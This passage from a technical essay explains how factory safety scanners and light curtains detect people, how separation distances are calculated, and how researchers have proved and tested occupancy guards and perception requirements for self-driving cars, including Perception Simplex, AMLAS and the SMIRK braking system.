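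The dark test cylinder is a worst case because dark surfaces return less light. Keyence limits the protective field for a 70-millimetre object to 4.2 metres and promises detection there down to a reflectance of 1.8%. A separate warning field, which engineers may not rely on for safety, extends to 10 metres but requires a reflectance of at least 20%. A pale trouser leg returns far more light than the test cylinder, so a scanner that can detect the cylinder should detect the leg too.

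This reasoning assumes that a larger or brighter object is never harder to detect than the test piece. That is usually true, but IEC notes that the scanner may miss a mirror-like object, which reflects most of the light in another direction. The minimum reflectance is based on people's clothing, so the scanner may also miss objects darker than the clothing considered. SICK warns that its scanner does not detect transparent objects. Very bright objects, such as bicycle reflectors and high-visibility vests, can distort the distance readings, so SICK adds 350 millimetres to the separation distance when one is within 6 metres of the field.

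### The separation distance

Detecting a person is useful only if the machine can stop before they reach it. The standard for this calculation is ISO 13855, and the usual formula is:

S = K × T + C

Here S is the distance from the dangerous part of the machine to the edge of the protective field. K is a person's approach speed, which the standard takes as 1.6 metres per second for walking. T is the total stopping time, including the response of the sensor and the control system, and C allows for how far a person can reach before the sensor detects them.

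If a machine takes 0.5 seconds in total to stop, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time. Adding 0.85 metres for the length of an arm gives a separation distance of 1.65 metres. The 0.85-metre allowance applies to a vertical field that a person walks through, and Leuze adds that designers must also check whether someone could reach over the top.

A horizontal field needs a larger allowance if it is close to the floor, because a person can lean over it while their legs are still outside. In Leuze's formula, the allowance C is 1,200 millimetres minus 0.4 times the height of the field, and never less than 850 millimetres. The table applies this formula and the one for the cylinder to the same machine.

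| Height of the field | Largest cylinder allowed | Reach allowance C | Separation distance S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor level | 50 mm | 1.20 m | 2.00 m |
| 300 mm | 70 mm | 1.08 m | 1.88 m |
| 875 mm | 108 mm | 0.85 m | 1.65 m |
| 1,000 mm | 117 mm | 0.85 m | 1.65 m |

A higher field allows a shorter distance but is easier to crawl under. SICK calls for extra protection against crawling when the field is above 300 millimetres. It also adds 65 millimetres for measurement error, which brings the distance for a field at 300 millimetres to about 1.95 metres. Leuze also reports a requirement to add at least 10% to the stopping time because brakes wear.

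SICK's manual dates from 2016, when the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 applied. The new IEC standard refers to the 2024 edition and replaces "minimum distance" with "separation distance", the term used here. The figures above show how the calculation works, but a designer would take the values for a real machine from the 2024 edition.

The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second is an assumption about the world, which Jackson distinguishes from the specification of the machine. A worker who runs toward the robot arm covers more than 0.8 metres while it stops, even if the scanner works perfectly. But the designer does not need to predict what any particular person will do, because the formula assumes that anyone who enters the field walks straight toward the danger at full walking speed.

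### Received light as evidence of empty space

A light curtain is older and simpler than a scanner. One post sends a row of parallel infrared beams to another post, which has a receiver for each beam. The machine may run only while the required beams reach their receivers. When a hand blocks one, the curtain's outputs switch off.

The arrangement is fail-safe because light is positive evidence that the space between the posts is empty. If an emitter burns out, a cable breaks or dirt covers a lens, no light arrives, and the machine stops just as it would for a hand. These faults cause false stops rather than misses. Light curtains and scanners also switch their outputs off when they lose power.

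Light reaching a receiver is evidence that the space is empty only if it came directly from the matching sender. Leuze warns that a shiny surface near the curtain can reflect enough light around an object to hide it. Light from a neighbouring curtain can also reach the wrong receiver. To prevent this, manufacturers specify a minimum distance from reflective surfaces and limit the angle over which the posts send and receive light. For the most dependable type, the limit is 2.5 degrees either side at 3 metres. Some curtains also code their beams, so that each receiver accepts only light with the expected code.

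Light curtains can allow for harmless objects without recognising them. Using a function called blanking, an engineer can let a conveyor table permanently block certain beams. The curtain then stops the machine if those beams become unblocked, for example because somebody removes the table. The exception is for an object of a set size in a set place, so the curtain still does not classify the object.

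A laser scanner lacks the curtain's built-in protection, so engineers have to add checks to restore it. The scanner stops the machine when light comes back from inside the field, so no return could mean an empty field, a very dark object in it, or a failed laser. For scanners with a rotating mirror, IEC suggests sweeping the beam across a reference object outside the detection zone on each turn. If the return from this object is missing or too weak, the scanner switches its outputs off and goes into a lock-out state. SICK's scanner does the same when its window becomes too dirty.

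A device's type determines how quickly it must catch its own faults. Under IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2018), the previous edition, a type 3 scanner had to lock out within its normal response time if a single fault stopped it from detecting the test piece. If the fault only degraded detection, for example by raising the smallest detectable size, the scanner had 5 seconds. A type 2 scanner could wait until its next periodic test. Leuze equates type 2 with PL c or SIL 1 and type 3 with PL d or SIL 2, and still gives 5 seconds for a type 3 device with reduced detection.

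A person can walk 8 metres in 5 seconds, so a type 3 device may briefly fail to protect someone. The designers accept this because the fault would have to occur in the few seconds before a person arrived. In the 2025 edition, IEC lengthened the corresponding limit for type 2 devices with frequent tests from 5 seconds to 1 minute.

A scanner can also work much like a light curtain if there is a fixed surface behind the field. SICK calls this reference contour monitoring. The engineer records the position of a door frame or floor, and the scanner switches its outputs off if the measured outline no longer matches. Its main purpose is to detect a scanner that someone has moved or knocked out of line. But a return from the door frame at the expected distance also shows that nothing opaque stood in the way. A person in clothing too dark to detect directly would block the light from the frame, so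 this check could detect someone the ordinary one would miss.

### Treating unseen space as occupied

A box between a scanner and a worker can block the scanner's light and hide the worker, however good the scanner's detection capability. To address this, the IEC requires that every point on a straight line from the edge of the detection zone to the sensor lie inside the monitored zone. The exception is a strip directly in front of the sensor, where detection is limited and the supplier must take other precautions.

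The rule guarantees that anything hiding part of the zone is also in the zone. If a box hides a worker in the zone, the scanner detects the box and stops the machine, so the guard does not need to estimate whether anyone is behind it.

The argument fails if an object is too small to trigger the scanner but large enough to hide part of a leg. SICK therefore tells installers to keep small objects such as cables out of the field, even if they do not cause a stop. Blanked objects also hide the area behind them, so Leuze recommends closing it off with mechanical barriers.

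Stopping for every object in a large zone is inconvenient when people and robots share a workspace. Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot keep moving, at a speed that depends on how far away the nearest person might be. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots, gives the distance that the system has to maintain:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sh is how far the person could move while the system reacts and the robot stops. Sr is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and Ss is how far it moves while braking. C is the reach allowance again, and the last two terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system does not measure the person's speed, it assumes they are walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second.

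If a robot moves at 1 metre per second and takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, a person could cover 0.64 metres before it stops. The robot itself would move 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking. Adding 0.85 metres for reach and 0.10 metres for position errors gives a required separation of 1.84 metres. If the robot slows to 0.25 metres per second and needs only 0.1 seconds to brake, the required separation falls to about 1.31 metres.

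Suppose a stack of pallets stands 1.5 metres from the robot and blocks the sensors' view of the space behind it. Engineers can record the pallets as a known object, so the robot doesn't have to treat them as a person, but they cannot do this for the hidden space. A cautious system treats that space as occupied and measures the distance to its nearest edge. At 1.5 metres, the robot may work at the slower speed but not the faster one, whether or not anyone is there. It can speed up once someone moves the pallets or another sensor shows that the space is empty.

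This approach applies the logic of the light curtain to a whole room. The system counts a region as empty only if it has evidence that it is. This slows the work, and the delay grows with the amount of space that the sensors cannot reach. In a factory, engineers can reduce the delay by adding sensors and rearranging the equipment.

### From machines to moving vehicles

Driverless factory vehicles use the same scanners, and the protective field moves with the vehicle. The field has to be longer than the vehicle's stopping distance, which SICK calculates as the braking distance plus the distance covered while the scanner and the vehicle's control system respond. SICK adds 65 millimetres for measurement error and up to 150 millimetres to protect the foot, because the scanner detects the leg and the foot sticks out in front of it.

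A vehicle that brakes at 1 metre per second squared and whose control system takes 0.1 seconds to respond needs a field about 0.9 metres long at 1 metre per second, 2.6 metres at 2 metres per second and 5.3 metres at 3 metres per second. The field must lengthen this quickly because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. SICK's longer-range model can monitor 5.5 metres at the resolution used to detect legs. With these figures, the vehicle could not safely go much faster than 3 metres per second, or about 11 km/h. Engineers commonly switch to shorter fields at lower speeds so that a slow vehicle doesn't stop for objects it could easily avoid.

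The calculation for vehicles is based on a more optimistic assumption about people than the one for fixed machines. SICK counts only the vehicle's speed and assumes that the person recognises the danger and stands still. If the person walked towards the vehicle at 1.6 metres per second, they would cover another 3.5 metres in the 2.2 seconds the vehicle takes to stop from 2 metres per second. The field would then have to be 6.1 metres long, which is beyond the scanner's range, rather than 2.6. The assumption is easier to defend in a warehouse, where workers know the vehicles and their routes, than on a street, where a guard would have to allow for worse behaviour at much higher speeds.

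IEC 61496-3 also does not cover "requirements and tests for outdoor application", and SICK lists its scanner as unsuitable for outdoor use. Carmakers therefore cannot use the factory scanner as it is, but they can use the same type of specification, which states the smallest and darkest object a sensor must detect and at what distance. Researchers have proved a guarantee of this kind for a lidar algorithm on road vehicles.

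## A worked case of a proved occupancy detector for cars

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a detectability condition for an existing lidar algorithm. Engineers can use this condition, an inequality, to determine which obstacles the algorithm is certain to detect, given their height and distance. The research group includes Lui Sha, who pioneered the Simplex architecture, and Marco Caccamo of the Technical University of Munich.

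They focused on misses because of four fatal crashes that US investigators had reported on. In three of these, the car's driving system did not detect a large object in its path: a truck, a white semi-trailer and a crash attenuator (a roadside cushion that absorbs impacts). In the fourth, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the pedestrian. An occupancy guard would not have classified the pedestrian at all. In a later paper, the group cautioned that these errors did not necessarily cause the crashes.

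### What counts as detecting an obstacle

Bansal and colleagues start from what a car must know to avoid hitting an obstacle, which is how far away the obstacle is and which stretch of road it blocks. The obstacle's height matters only if the car could pass underneath, as with an overhead sign.

An error in distance is dangerous only when the guard places an obstacle farther away than it really is, because the car may then brake too late. Placing the obstacle too close makes the car brake too early. All sensors make distance errors, so the requirement sets a maximum overestimate, and engineers always assume an error of that size when they calculate stopping distances.

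The blocked stretch of road is defined as a straight line through the obstacle's nearest point to the sensor. The line is perpendicular to the direction from the sensor to that point and as wide as the obstacle appears from the car. The car cannot cross it without a collision. An obstacle counts as detected if the guard's detections, projected onto this line, cover at least a minimum share of it and the guard does not overestimate the distance by more than the limit.

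A program can apply this rule to any kind of obstacle. Like the factory standard, the rule is only a partial specification, because it sets no limit on false detections.

As with the factory scanner, the guard does not have to detect anything completely hidden behind an obstacle it has detected. This exemption applies to each lidar scan separately. If a child steps out from behind a parked van, the guard must detect the child in the next scan.

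### Why avoiding collisions needs no classes

Bansal and colleagues give a short mathematical argument that a car can avoid collisions without classifying anything. Let X be the set of all positions on the road and let O₁ to O_M be the regions that the M obstacles occupy. The car succeeds if it reaches its destination without entering any of these regions on the way. Write 1_S(x) for a function that equals 1 when position x is in the set S and 0 when it is not. The condition for a safe position x then has two equivalent forms:

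1_{X∖O₁}(x) × … × 1_{X∖O_M}(x) = 1_{X∖(O₁ ∪ … ∪ O_M)}(x)

The left side checks the obstacles one at a time, while the right side checks only whether x lies outside their union, the occupied area. The two sides are always equivalent, so a planner that knows the occupied area can solve the same problem as one that knows each obstacle separately. If a cyclist is leaning against a van, the guard can treat the two as a single shape.

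The algebra is sound, but it assumes the occupied area is known at every moment, including future ones. Where something will be in two seconds depends partly on what it is, since a dog is more likely to move than a parked van. A guard that doesn't classify obstacles has to measure each one's velocity or assume a high one. Bansal and colleagues accept this, and agree that classification helps predict movement and plan manoeuvres. The argument also treats all collisions as equally bad.

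### How the algorithm separates obstacles from road

The algorithm is Depth Clustering, which Igor Bogoslavskyi and Cyrill Stachniss published in 2016. Bansal and colleagues analysed it using the roof lidar from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recordings from self-driving cars. This lidar sits about 2.18 metres above the road and has 64 lasers, aimed at angles from 2.4 degrees above the horizontal to 17.6 degrees below it. It rotates in steps of 0.136 degrees and records a column of up to 64 distances at each step.

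The part of the algorithm that Bansal and colleagues analysed, called ground removal, works through each column from the bottom:

1. Treat the lowest return as a point on the ground.
2. Draw a line from each return to the next one up, and calculate the angle α between this line and the horizontal. On a flat road α is 0 degrees, and on a vertical surface it is 90 degrees.
3. Compare α with the angle for the previous pair of returns. If the two differ by more than a threshold of 10 degrees, mark the upper return as part of an obstacle.
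4. Mark every return above it in the column as part of an obstacle too.

If R is the measured distance for a beam and ξ is the beam's angle below the horizontal, the angle for beam r is:

α_r = arctan( |R_{r−1} sin ξ_{r−1} − R_r sin ξ_r| / |R_{r−1} cos ξ_{r−1} − R_r cos ξ_r| )

The numerator is the height difference between the two returns and the denominator is the horizontal distance between them. The calculation uses nothing learned from training. The whole algorithm takes 40 milliseconds to process about 170,000 points on one core of a small embedded computer. Step 4 makes false detections more likely, because the road surface beyond a low object also counts as an obstacle if it is in the same column.

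### The detectability condition and its proof

Suppose an upright obstacle of height h stands on flat ground at distance D, and the lidar is at height H_L. At that distance, beam r is at this height above the road:

H_r(D) = H_L − D tan ξ_r

Let r be the lowest beam that is still above the road when it reaches the obstacle. The beam below it, r−1, therefore hits the road in front of the obstacle. Theorem 1 states that the algorithm detects the obstacle if and only if one of these conditions holds:

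- h ≥ H_{r+1}(D)
- H_r(D) ≤ h < H_{r+1}(D), and arctan( H_r(D) / |D − H_L / tan ξ_{r−1}| ) > α_th

Here α_th is the threshold angle. In words, either the obstacle is tall enough for at least two beams to hit it, or exactly one beam hits it and the line from the road up to the point where the beam hits is steeper than α_th.

In the proof for two beams, the angle rises from 0 degrees on the road to α_r, and then to 90 degrees on the obstacle's face. These two changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one of them is 45 degrees or more. The algorithm is therefore certain to detect the obstacle if its threshold is below 45 degrees. With only one beam on the obstacle, there is just the first change, so the algorithm detects the obstacle only if α_r exceeds the threshold.

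Suppose, for illustration, that an obstacle is 30 metres away and neighbouring beams point 4.3, 4.0 and 3.7 degrees below the horizontal. The 4.3-degree beam hits the road at about 29 metres. The other two hit the obstacle at heights of about 9 and 24 centimetres, if it is tall enough. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle taller than 24 centimetres, because two beams hit it. Only the 4.0-degree beam hits an object 20 centimetres tall. The line from where the 4.3-degree beam hits the road to where the 4.0-degree beam hits the object rises at only about 5 degrees, which is below the threshold, so the algorithm treats the object as road.

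The minimum height jumps up and down with distance as different beams reach the obstacle. To get a rule that people can use, Bansal and colleagues drew a straight line above all the jumps:

h ≥ aD + b

The constants a and b depend on the lidar and the threshold. An obstacle that satisfies this inequality is always detectable, and others may be too. The exact minimum height, without the extra margin of the straight line, was under half a metre everywhere within the lidar's 75-metre range. A standing adult is well above this height, but someone lying in the road may be only about 25 centimetres high, so the guarantee might cover them only at shorter distances.

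Bansal and colleagues extended the theorem to obstacles with sloping faces, obstacles raised off the ground and roads that change gradient. They also derived limits on how far errors in the distance readings can change the angles, but plotted the minimum heights without such errors. In the example above, errors of 2 centimetres in each reading could make the obstacle's vertical face appear to slope at about 76 degrees, but one of the two changes would still be at least 38 degrees, well above the threshold.

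The proof covers only ground removal. The full algorithm then groups the marked points into objects and filters out noise, and the theorem does not rule out that these later steps discard a real obstacle.

### The validity assumptions

The condition holds only under three assumptions:

- Every beam that meets a solid surface within range sends back a signal strong enough for the lidar to record. Rain, fog, smoke and dust can break this assumption, as can surfaces that are extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent.
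- The obstacle is wide enough for a column of beams to hit it. The required width is the distance multiplied by the angle between columns in radians, which is about 7 centimetres at 30 metres and 18 centimetres at 75 metres.
- At least one beam in the column hits the ground in front of the obstacle. The lowest beam of the Waymo lidar reaches the road 6.7 metres away, so the car needs extra sensors, mounted lower, to detect anything closer.

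The assumption about returning beams serves the same purpose as the minimum reflectance specified for factory scanners, but Bansal and colleagues don't specify a minimum. To use their condition in a product, a carmaker would have to establish how dark a surface the lidar can detect at each distance.

### The test on recorded drives

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes, which they chose at random from the 202 in the Waymo validation set. The scenes included heavy and light traffic, residential streets with pedestrians, city driving and motorways. The researchers compared the algorithm's detections with boxes that people had drawn around vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and unidentified objects.

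The algorithm was allowed to overestimate a distance by up to 10 centimetres plus 5% of the true distance, which is 1.6 metres at 30 metres. Its detections had to cover at least 75% of the line that the obstacle blocks.

| Stage of the test | Number |
|---|---|
| Labelled obstacles | 98,224 |
| Left after removing those closer than 6.7 metres | 93,030 |
| Left after removing those that posed no risk of collision | 7,565 |
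| Detected, according to the automatic check | 7,402 |
| Apparent misses | 163 |
| Apparent misses put down to inaccurate labels | 153 |
| Apparent misses put down to split detections | 10 |
| Misses remaining | 0 |

The researchers inspected all 163 apparent misses by eye. In 153 cases, they judged the labelled box to be larger than the real obstacle or in the wrong place. In one of these, the detections covered 73.5% of the line, just short of the requirement. In the other 10 cases, the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes, and the automatic check had counted only one of them.

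These explanations are plausible, because hand-drawn boxes are often loose and, given the geometry, the algorithm should find objects of this size. But the claim of zero misses depends on the researchers' inspection of their own system's results, and the paper describes no independent check. Without that inspection, the miss rate would be 163 out of 7,565, or about 2.2%. The researchers also inspected only the apparent misses, so they would not have noticed an inaccurate label that made a real miss look like a detection.

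The sample is also effectively smaller than 7,565 cases, because the labels count the same obstacle again in each frame of a recording. The 10 split detections, for example, were all of one vehicle in consecutive frames. If the cases were independent, finding no misses would imply with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below about 0.04%. If each scene counts as a single trial, 16 scenes without a miss are compatible, at the same confidence level, with up to about 17% of such scenes containing one. The true uncertainty lies between these figures.

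Choosing clear weather meant beams were likely to return as the theorem assumes. The test therefore supports the theorem when the theorem's assumptions hold, but it doesn't show how often they hold on real roads. It also excluded 5,194 labelled obstacles closer than 6.7 metres, which a car would have to detect with other sensors.

Bansal and colleagues did not measure false detections and left reducing them to future work. This matters for interpreting the zero misses, because the requirement accepts any underestimate of distance. If the algorithm wrongly reported something between the car and a pedestrian, the automatic check could count the pedestrian as detected. The car would stop, but the same error would also make it stop when no pedestrian was there.

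### From the condition to a maximum speed

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, built a guard around this algorithm and derived the speed below which the guard can always stop the car in time. A regulator or developer chooses the smallest obstacle height that the car must detect. The researchers imagine a rule that sets this height at 10 centimetres and requires all vehicles and structures on the road to be taller. The detectability condition then gives the greatest distance at which the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of the chosen height. If the lidar's own range is shorter, for example because of fog, that range applies instead.

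Subtracting a safety margin leaves the distance S in which the car must stop. If the car travels at speed v, takes time L to react and brakes with deceleration B, it needs a distance of vL + v²/(2B). Setting this equal to S and solving for v gives the maximum safe speed:

v = √((BL)² + 2BS) − BL

In their simulation, Bansal and colleagues used a minimum obstacle height of 0.75 metres (for the back of a saloon car), a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, a reaction time of 0.01 seconds and a margin of 0.1 metres. These values gave a maximum speed of 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 km/h, which implies a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres, but the gaps between its beams limited the distance at which detection was certain. It had only 32 beams, spread over about twice the vertical angle of Waymo's 64.

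This lidar also rotated in steps of a full degree, so neighbouring columns are about 37 centimetres apart at 21 metres, and a person standing sideways could fit between them. The calculated speed therefore protects a stationary car ahead better than it protects a pedestrian.

The reaction time was optimistic. The formula requires the worst case, and the researchers measured up to 38 milliseconds for detection and up to 10 for the guard's decision, or 48 in total. That lowers the maximum speed to about 17.4 metres per second. The measurements exclude time spent waiting for sensor data. A lidar that rotates ten times a second could add another 100 milliseconds, which would lower the speed to about 16.7 metres per second.

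### When the guard forces a stop

The complex part of Perception Simplex is Apollo 5.0, Baidu's open-source driving software. The guard runs Depth Clustering alongside it and compares the two sets of detections whenever either changes. For each obstacle the guard finds, it checks whether Apollo's detections cover that obstacle, using the requirement for distance and blocked road described above. If they do, the guard does nothing.

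If Apollo has missed the obstacle, the guard calculates everywhere the obstacle could go, given its position, its velocity and an assumed maximum acceleration. If the obstacle could enter the car's planned path before the car could stop, the guard applies the brakes. For stationary obstacles, the proof of safety is that the guard is certain to find any that are tall enough and within the guaranteed distance. If Apollo has missed one and the car is heading for it, the guard brakes, and the car stops before reaching it, provided it was below the maximum speed.

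The guard protects only against missed detections. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. If Apollo fails to detect the deer, the guard brakes. Once Apollo detects it, the guard releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. They reason that hitting the deer might be the best available choice, for example if swerving would cause a worse crash, and that the guard cannot determine this.

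This design would fail the thought experiment in which the complex part is malicious. A malicious Apollo could report a pedestrian correctly and still drive into them. It could also report an imaginary object that covers the pedestrian, so that the guard would not detect a miss. The check for possible collisions also relies on Apollo's own report of its planned path. A guard that braked for every obstacle in the car's path, whatever Apollo reported, would avoid the first two problems but cause many more stops.

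### What the simulations showed

Bansal and colleagues tested the guard in a driving simulator with a stationary vehicle in the car's lane. They used eight starting speeds from 5 to 40 metres per second and ten starting distances from 10 to 100 metres. They ran each combination ten times in each of three configurations, for 2,400 runs in total. In the first, Apollo drove alone. In the second, the car braked from the start, which gave the best outcome braking could achieve. In the third, they deleted the obstacle from Apollo's detections, so that only the guard could respond to it.

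Below the calculated maximum of 17.71 metres per second, the outcomes with deleted detections matched those with immediate braking. The car could still crash if it started too close to an obstacle. At 15 metres per second it needs 15 metres to stop, so no guard could prevent a crash with an obstacle 10 metres away. Only the starting speeds of 5, 10 and 15 metres per second were below the maximum, so 300 runs tested the guard within its guarantee.

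Above the maximum, the guard had more collisions than immediate braking, as expected, but it still stopped the car safely in some runs. The researchers attribute these safe stops partly to the guard sometimes detecting obstacles beyond the guaranteed distance. False detections also helped by making the car brake early.

They tested how the guard affects normal driving in a separate scenario with no deleted detections. The car started at 1 metre per second, 50 metres from an obstacle in the next lane. It braked slightly more with the guard than without it, but brief false detections had little effect on its speed. One slow scenario is weak evidence about ordinary traffic, and they do not report how many false stops the guard would cause per hour or per kilometre. In their 2026 paper on a successor design, Synergistic Simplex, Bansal and colleagues write that the guard can reduce performance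 substantially even when the learned system makes no errors.

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to air taxis and reports no collisions in simulated landings.

For road vehicles, the proved maximum speed applies to obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car. The group says this suits motorways, where barriers separate oncoming traffic. In 2026 they still described crossing traffic as an open problem, so the proof does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the road.

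## The position that perception can be specified by its effect on safety

It is hard to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so some researchers start from an outcome that is easier to define and that the vehicle must avoid, such as a collision. They then work back to the perception errors that could cause one. Under this approach, an error that could never contribute to a collision does not count against the network.

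Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, concede that the correctness of perception models is "hard if not impossible to specify", but point out that the safety requirement for the whole system is usually fairly obvious. For example, a lane is difficult to define by pixel brightness, but a lane-keeping car clearly has to stay inside it.

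On this view, the same error can be harmless or fatal, depending on the situation. If a network places a pedestrian half a metre to one side of their true position, the car has time to correct the mistake when the pedestrian is 60 metres away, but may drive into them when they are 10 metres away at the edge of the lane. The danger also depends on how long an error lasts. If the network fails to detect the pedestrian for a tenth of a second, the car's motion may not change, but a failure lasting three seconds may kill them.

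Engineers have written requirements for perception systems as limits on error measured against labelled data, logical rules for the network's output, and error bounds derived from the control software.

### Error limits measured against labelled data

The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* gives an example of deriving a numerical requirement from a hazard in steps. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, its detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. This requirement applies whatever technology the detector uses. For a network that draws boxes around people, developers then define "correct position" to mean that no box may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that encloses the whole pedestrian. If the smallest box is 40 pixels wide and 120 high, the network's box may be at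 most 44 by 132.

The rule is exact but covers little by itself. It limits only how large a box can be, so a box around the person's feet would satisfy it. It also applies only to boxes that the network produces, so a network that draws no box would satisfy it too. Other examples in AMLAS fill some of these gaps by requiring the network to detect any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever the person's pose and in all the lighting in which it will operate.

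Developers can validate such numbers by asking experts to review them or by simulating a system that meets them exactly and checking whether it is safe. If a simulated car still stops for everyone when its detector is wrong 7% of the time, then 93% accuracy is enough for the simulated scenarios. The pattern of errors also matters. The guidance gives the example of a 40 mph sign, which is less dangerous to misread as 30 than as 70.

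*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that brakes for pedestrians on country roads. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built SMIRK in a simulator and warn against using it in a real vehicle. A radar finds objects ahead, and a program calculates each object's time to collision, which is how long the car would take to reach it. A neural network then checks whether the part of the camera image where the radar found the object shows a pedestrian.

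SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something else, which they call ghost braking, and the driver cannot counteract this. To address misses, they require the network to recognise a pedestrian whenever the radar gives a time to collision of less than 4 seconds. They took this threshold from an earlier system and checked it against braking distances at different speeds.

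A car at 50 km/h travels about 56 metres in 4 seconds. Stopping takes about 16 metres on a dry road, so the car can travel another 40 metres before it has to brake. That takes 2.8 seconds, during which a camera taking ten images per second gives the network about 28 chances to recognise the pedestrian. If the network misses the pedestrian in a few of those images, the car may still be able to stop in time.

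The team then set six numerical requirements for objects with a time to collision below 4 seconds. The right-hand column shows what a guard would need to check each one on the road.

| Requirement for SMIRK's network | What a guard would need |
|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians within 80 m with an accuracy of 93% | To know which objects are pedestrians |
| Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m | To know where every pedestrian is |
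| Produce at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | To know which objects are not pedestrians |
| In 99% of sequences of five images, miss no pedestrian within 80 m in more than one image | To know where every pedestrian is |
| Place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position | A separate and more accurate position measurement |
| Process at least ten images per second | A clock |

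Only the last is easy to check while driving, because checking the others requires the ground truth, which a guard doesn't have. Even with labels, developers must decide what counts as the truth. For example, "within 50 cm" of a person is ambiguous until they say which part of the body the label marks. One AMLAS example uses the part nearest the roadway.

The requirement for sequences comes closest to describing danger. If the network missed 7% of pedestrians in each image and its errors were independent, it would miss a given pedestrian at least twice in about 4% of five-image sequences, four times the permitted 1%. To meet the limit, it could miss at most about 3.3% per image.

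Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because successive images are almost identical. Suppose the network never recognises 7% of pedestrians and always recognises the rest. It would meet the limit on missed pedestrians, but it would fail in 7% of sequences, and the car would get no warning about those people. The sequence requirement rules this network out, but it still permits 1% of sequences to go wrong, with no limit on how badly. The 93% is also not based on a tolerable number of collisions, because Borg and colleagues reused it from the example in AMLAS.

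Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, also considers a complete specification infeasible for almost all uses of machine learning, and instead writes safety as a contract:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here A(i) means that the input meets the assumptions about the surroundings and the vehicle, M(i) is the system's output, and G is the guarantee that this output must satisfy. For a pedestrian detector, G requires that in any sequence of N images, the system detects each pedestrian in the critical range often enough, and places them accurately enough, to avoid a collision.

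Developers have to choose values for the critical range, N, the detection rate and the permitted error in position, and these values depend on one another. For example, if the system may take ten images, or one second, to detect somebody, a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in that time. The car needs another 16 metres to stop, so the critical range must be at least 30 metres.

Nobody can test every input, so Burton accepts a system if it meets its guarantee with high enough probability. If P(i) is the probability that input i occurs on the road and AC is the acceptance criterion, the condition is:

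Σ P(i) over inputs that satisfy A and G ÷ Σ P(i) over inputs that satisfy A ≥ AC

P(i) is never known exactly, so developers use the failure rate they measure in tests. This can mislead them when test conditions differ from driving conditions. Suppose a detector fails on 1% of daytime images and 5% of night-time images. If 10% of the test images were taken at night, its measured failure rate is 1.4%. In a car that does 40% of its driving at night, the rate would be 2.6%.

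Burton also considers measures that act while the car is driving, and judges each by its diagnostic coverage, the proportion of errors it catches. If a network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a measure catches 90% of those misses, one in 10,000 is still missed. He expects good coverage of false positives to be possible, because a program can filter out implausible reports. He warns that effective measures for misses may not exist, in which case developers have to prevent more misses during design. He does suggest analysing radar data for places where the camera network may have overlooked something.

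This suggestion only partly works for SMIRK. A guard could detect that the radar has found an object less than 4 seconds away and that the network has reported no pedestrian there. This happens both when the network misses a person and when it correctly ignores a traffic cone. A guard that braked in every such case would brake for every pedestrian the radar detected and the network missed, but it would also violate the "only if" half of SMIRK's requirement, which leaves animals and other obstacles to separate systems in the car.

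SMIRK includes a run-time check, called a safety cage, which protects against ghost braking by rejecting camera input that does not resemble the training data. But if a real pedestrian looked unfamiliar enough, the cage could discard a correct detection and cause the system to miss the pedestrian.

### Enlarging the box

Limits on position errors allow a simple safeguard on the road. If testing has established that the network places people within 50 centimetres of their true position, the planning software can add a 50-centimetre margin on every side of the reported position. The true position must then lie inside the enlarged area, so the software does not need to determine it exactly.

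Developers often measure the accuracy of a box by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. A minimum IoU also determines how large a margin is safe.

Suppose the predicted box has width w and the true box sticks out beyond one side of it by a distance e. The area they share is at most w wide, while the area they cover together stretches across at least w + e. The IoU therefore cannot exceed w/(w + e). If tests show that it is never below t, then:

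e ≤ w × (1/t − 1)

For a predicted box 0.6 metres wide, a minimum IoU of 0.8 gives a margin of 15 centimetres on each side. A minimum of 0.5 gives 60 centimetres on each side, so the enlarged box is 1.8 metres wide, about half a traffic lane. The same formula applies to the box's other dimension.

The multiplication is easy to verify, but the minimum IoU comes from tests on labelled data, so it belongs among the validity assumptions. The margin also corrects only imprecise boxes, because a person the network misses has no box to enlarge.

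### Rules for the output stream

Some rules need no labels because they compare the network's output with itself over time. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) developed a language for writing such rules, Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*. They cite the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and so could not predict the pedestrian's path.

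One of their rules is that the system must give a new object a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. With the symbols slightly simplified, the part about keeping the class is:

□ ∀a@x. ( C(a) > 0 ⇒ □ ∀b. ( (F − x ≥ 1 ∧ b = a) ⇒ C(b) = C(a) ) )

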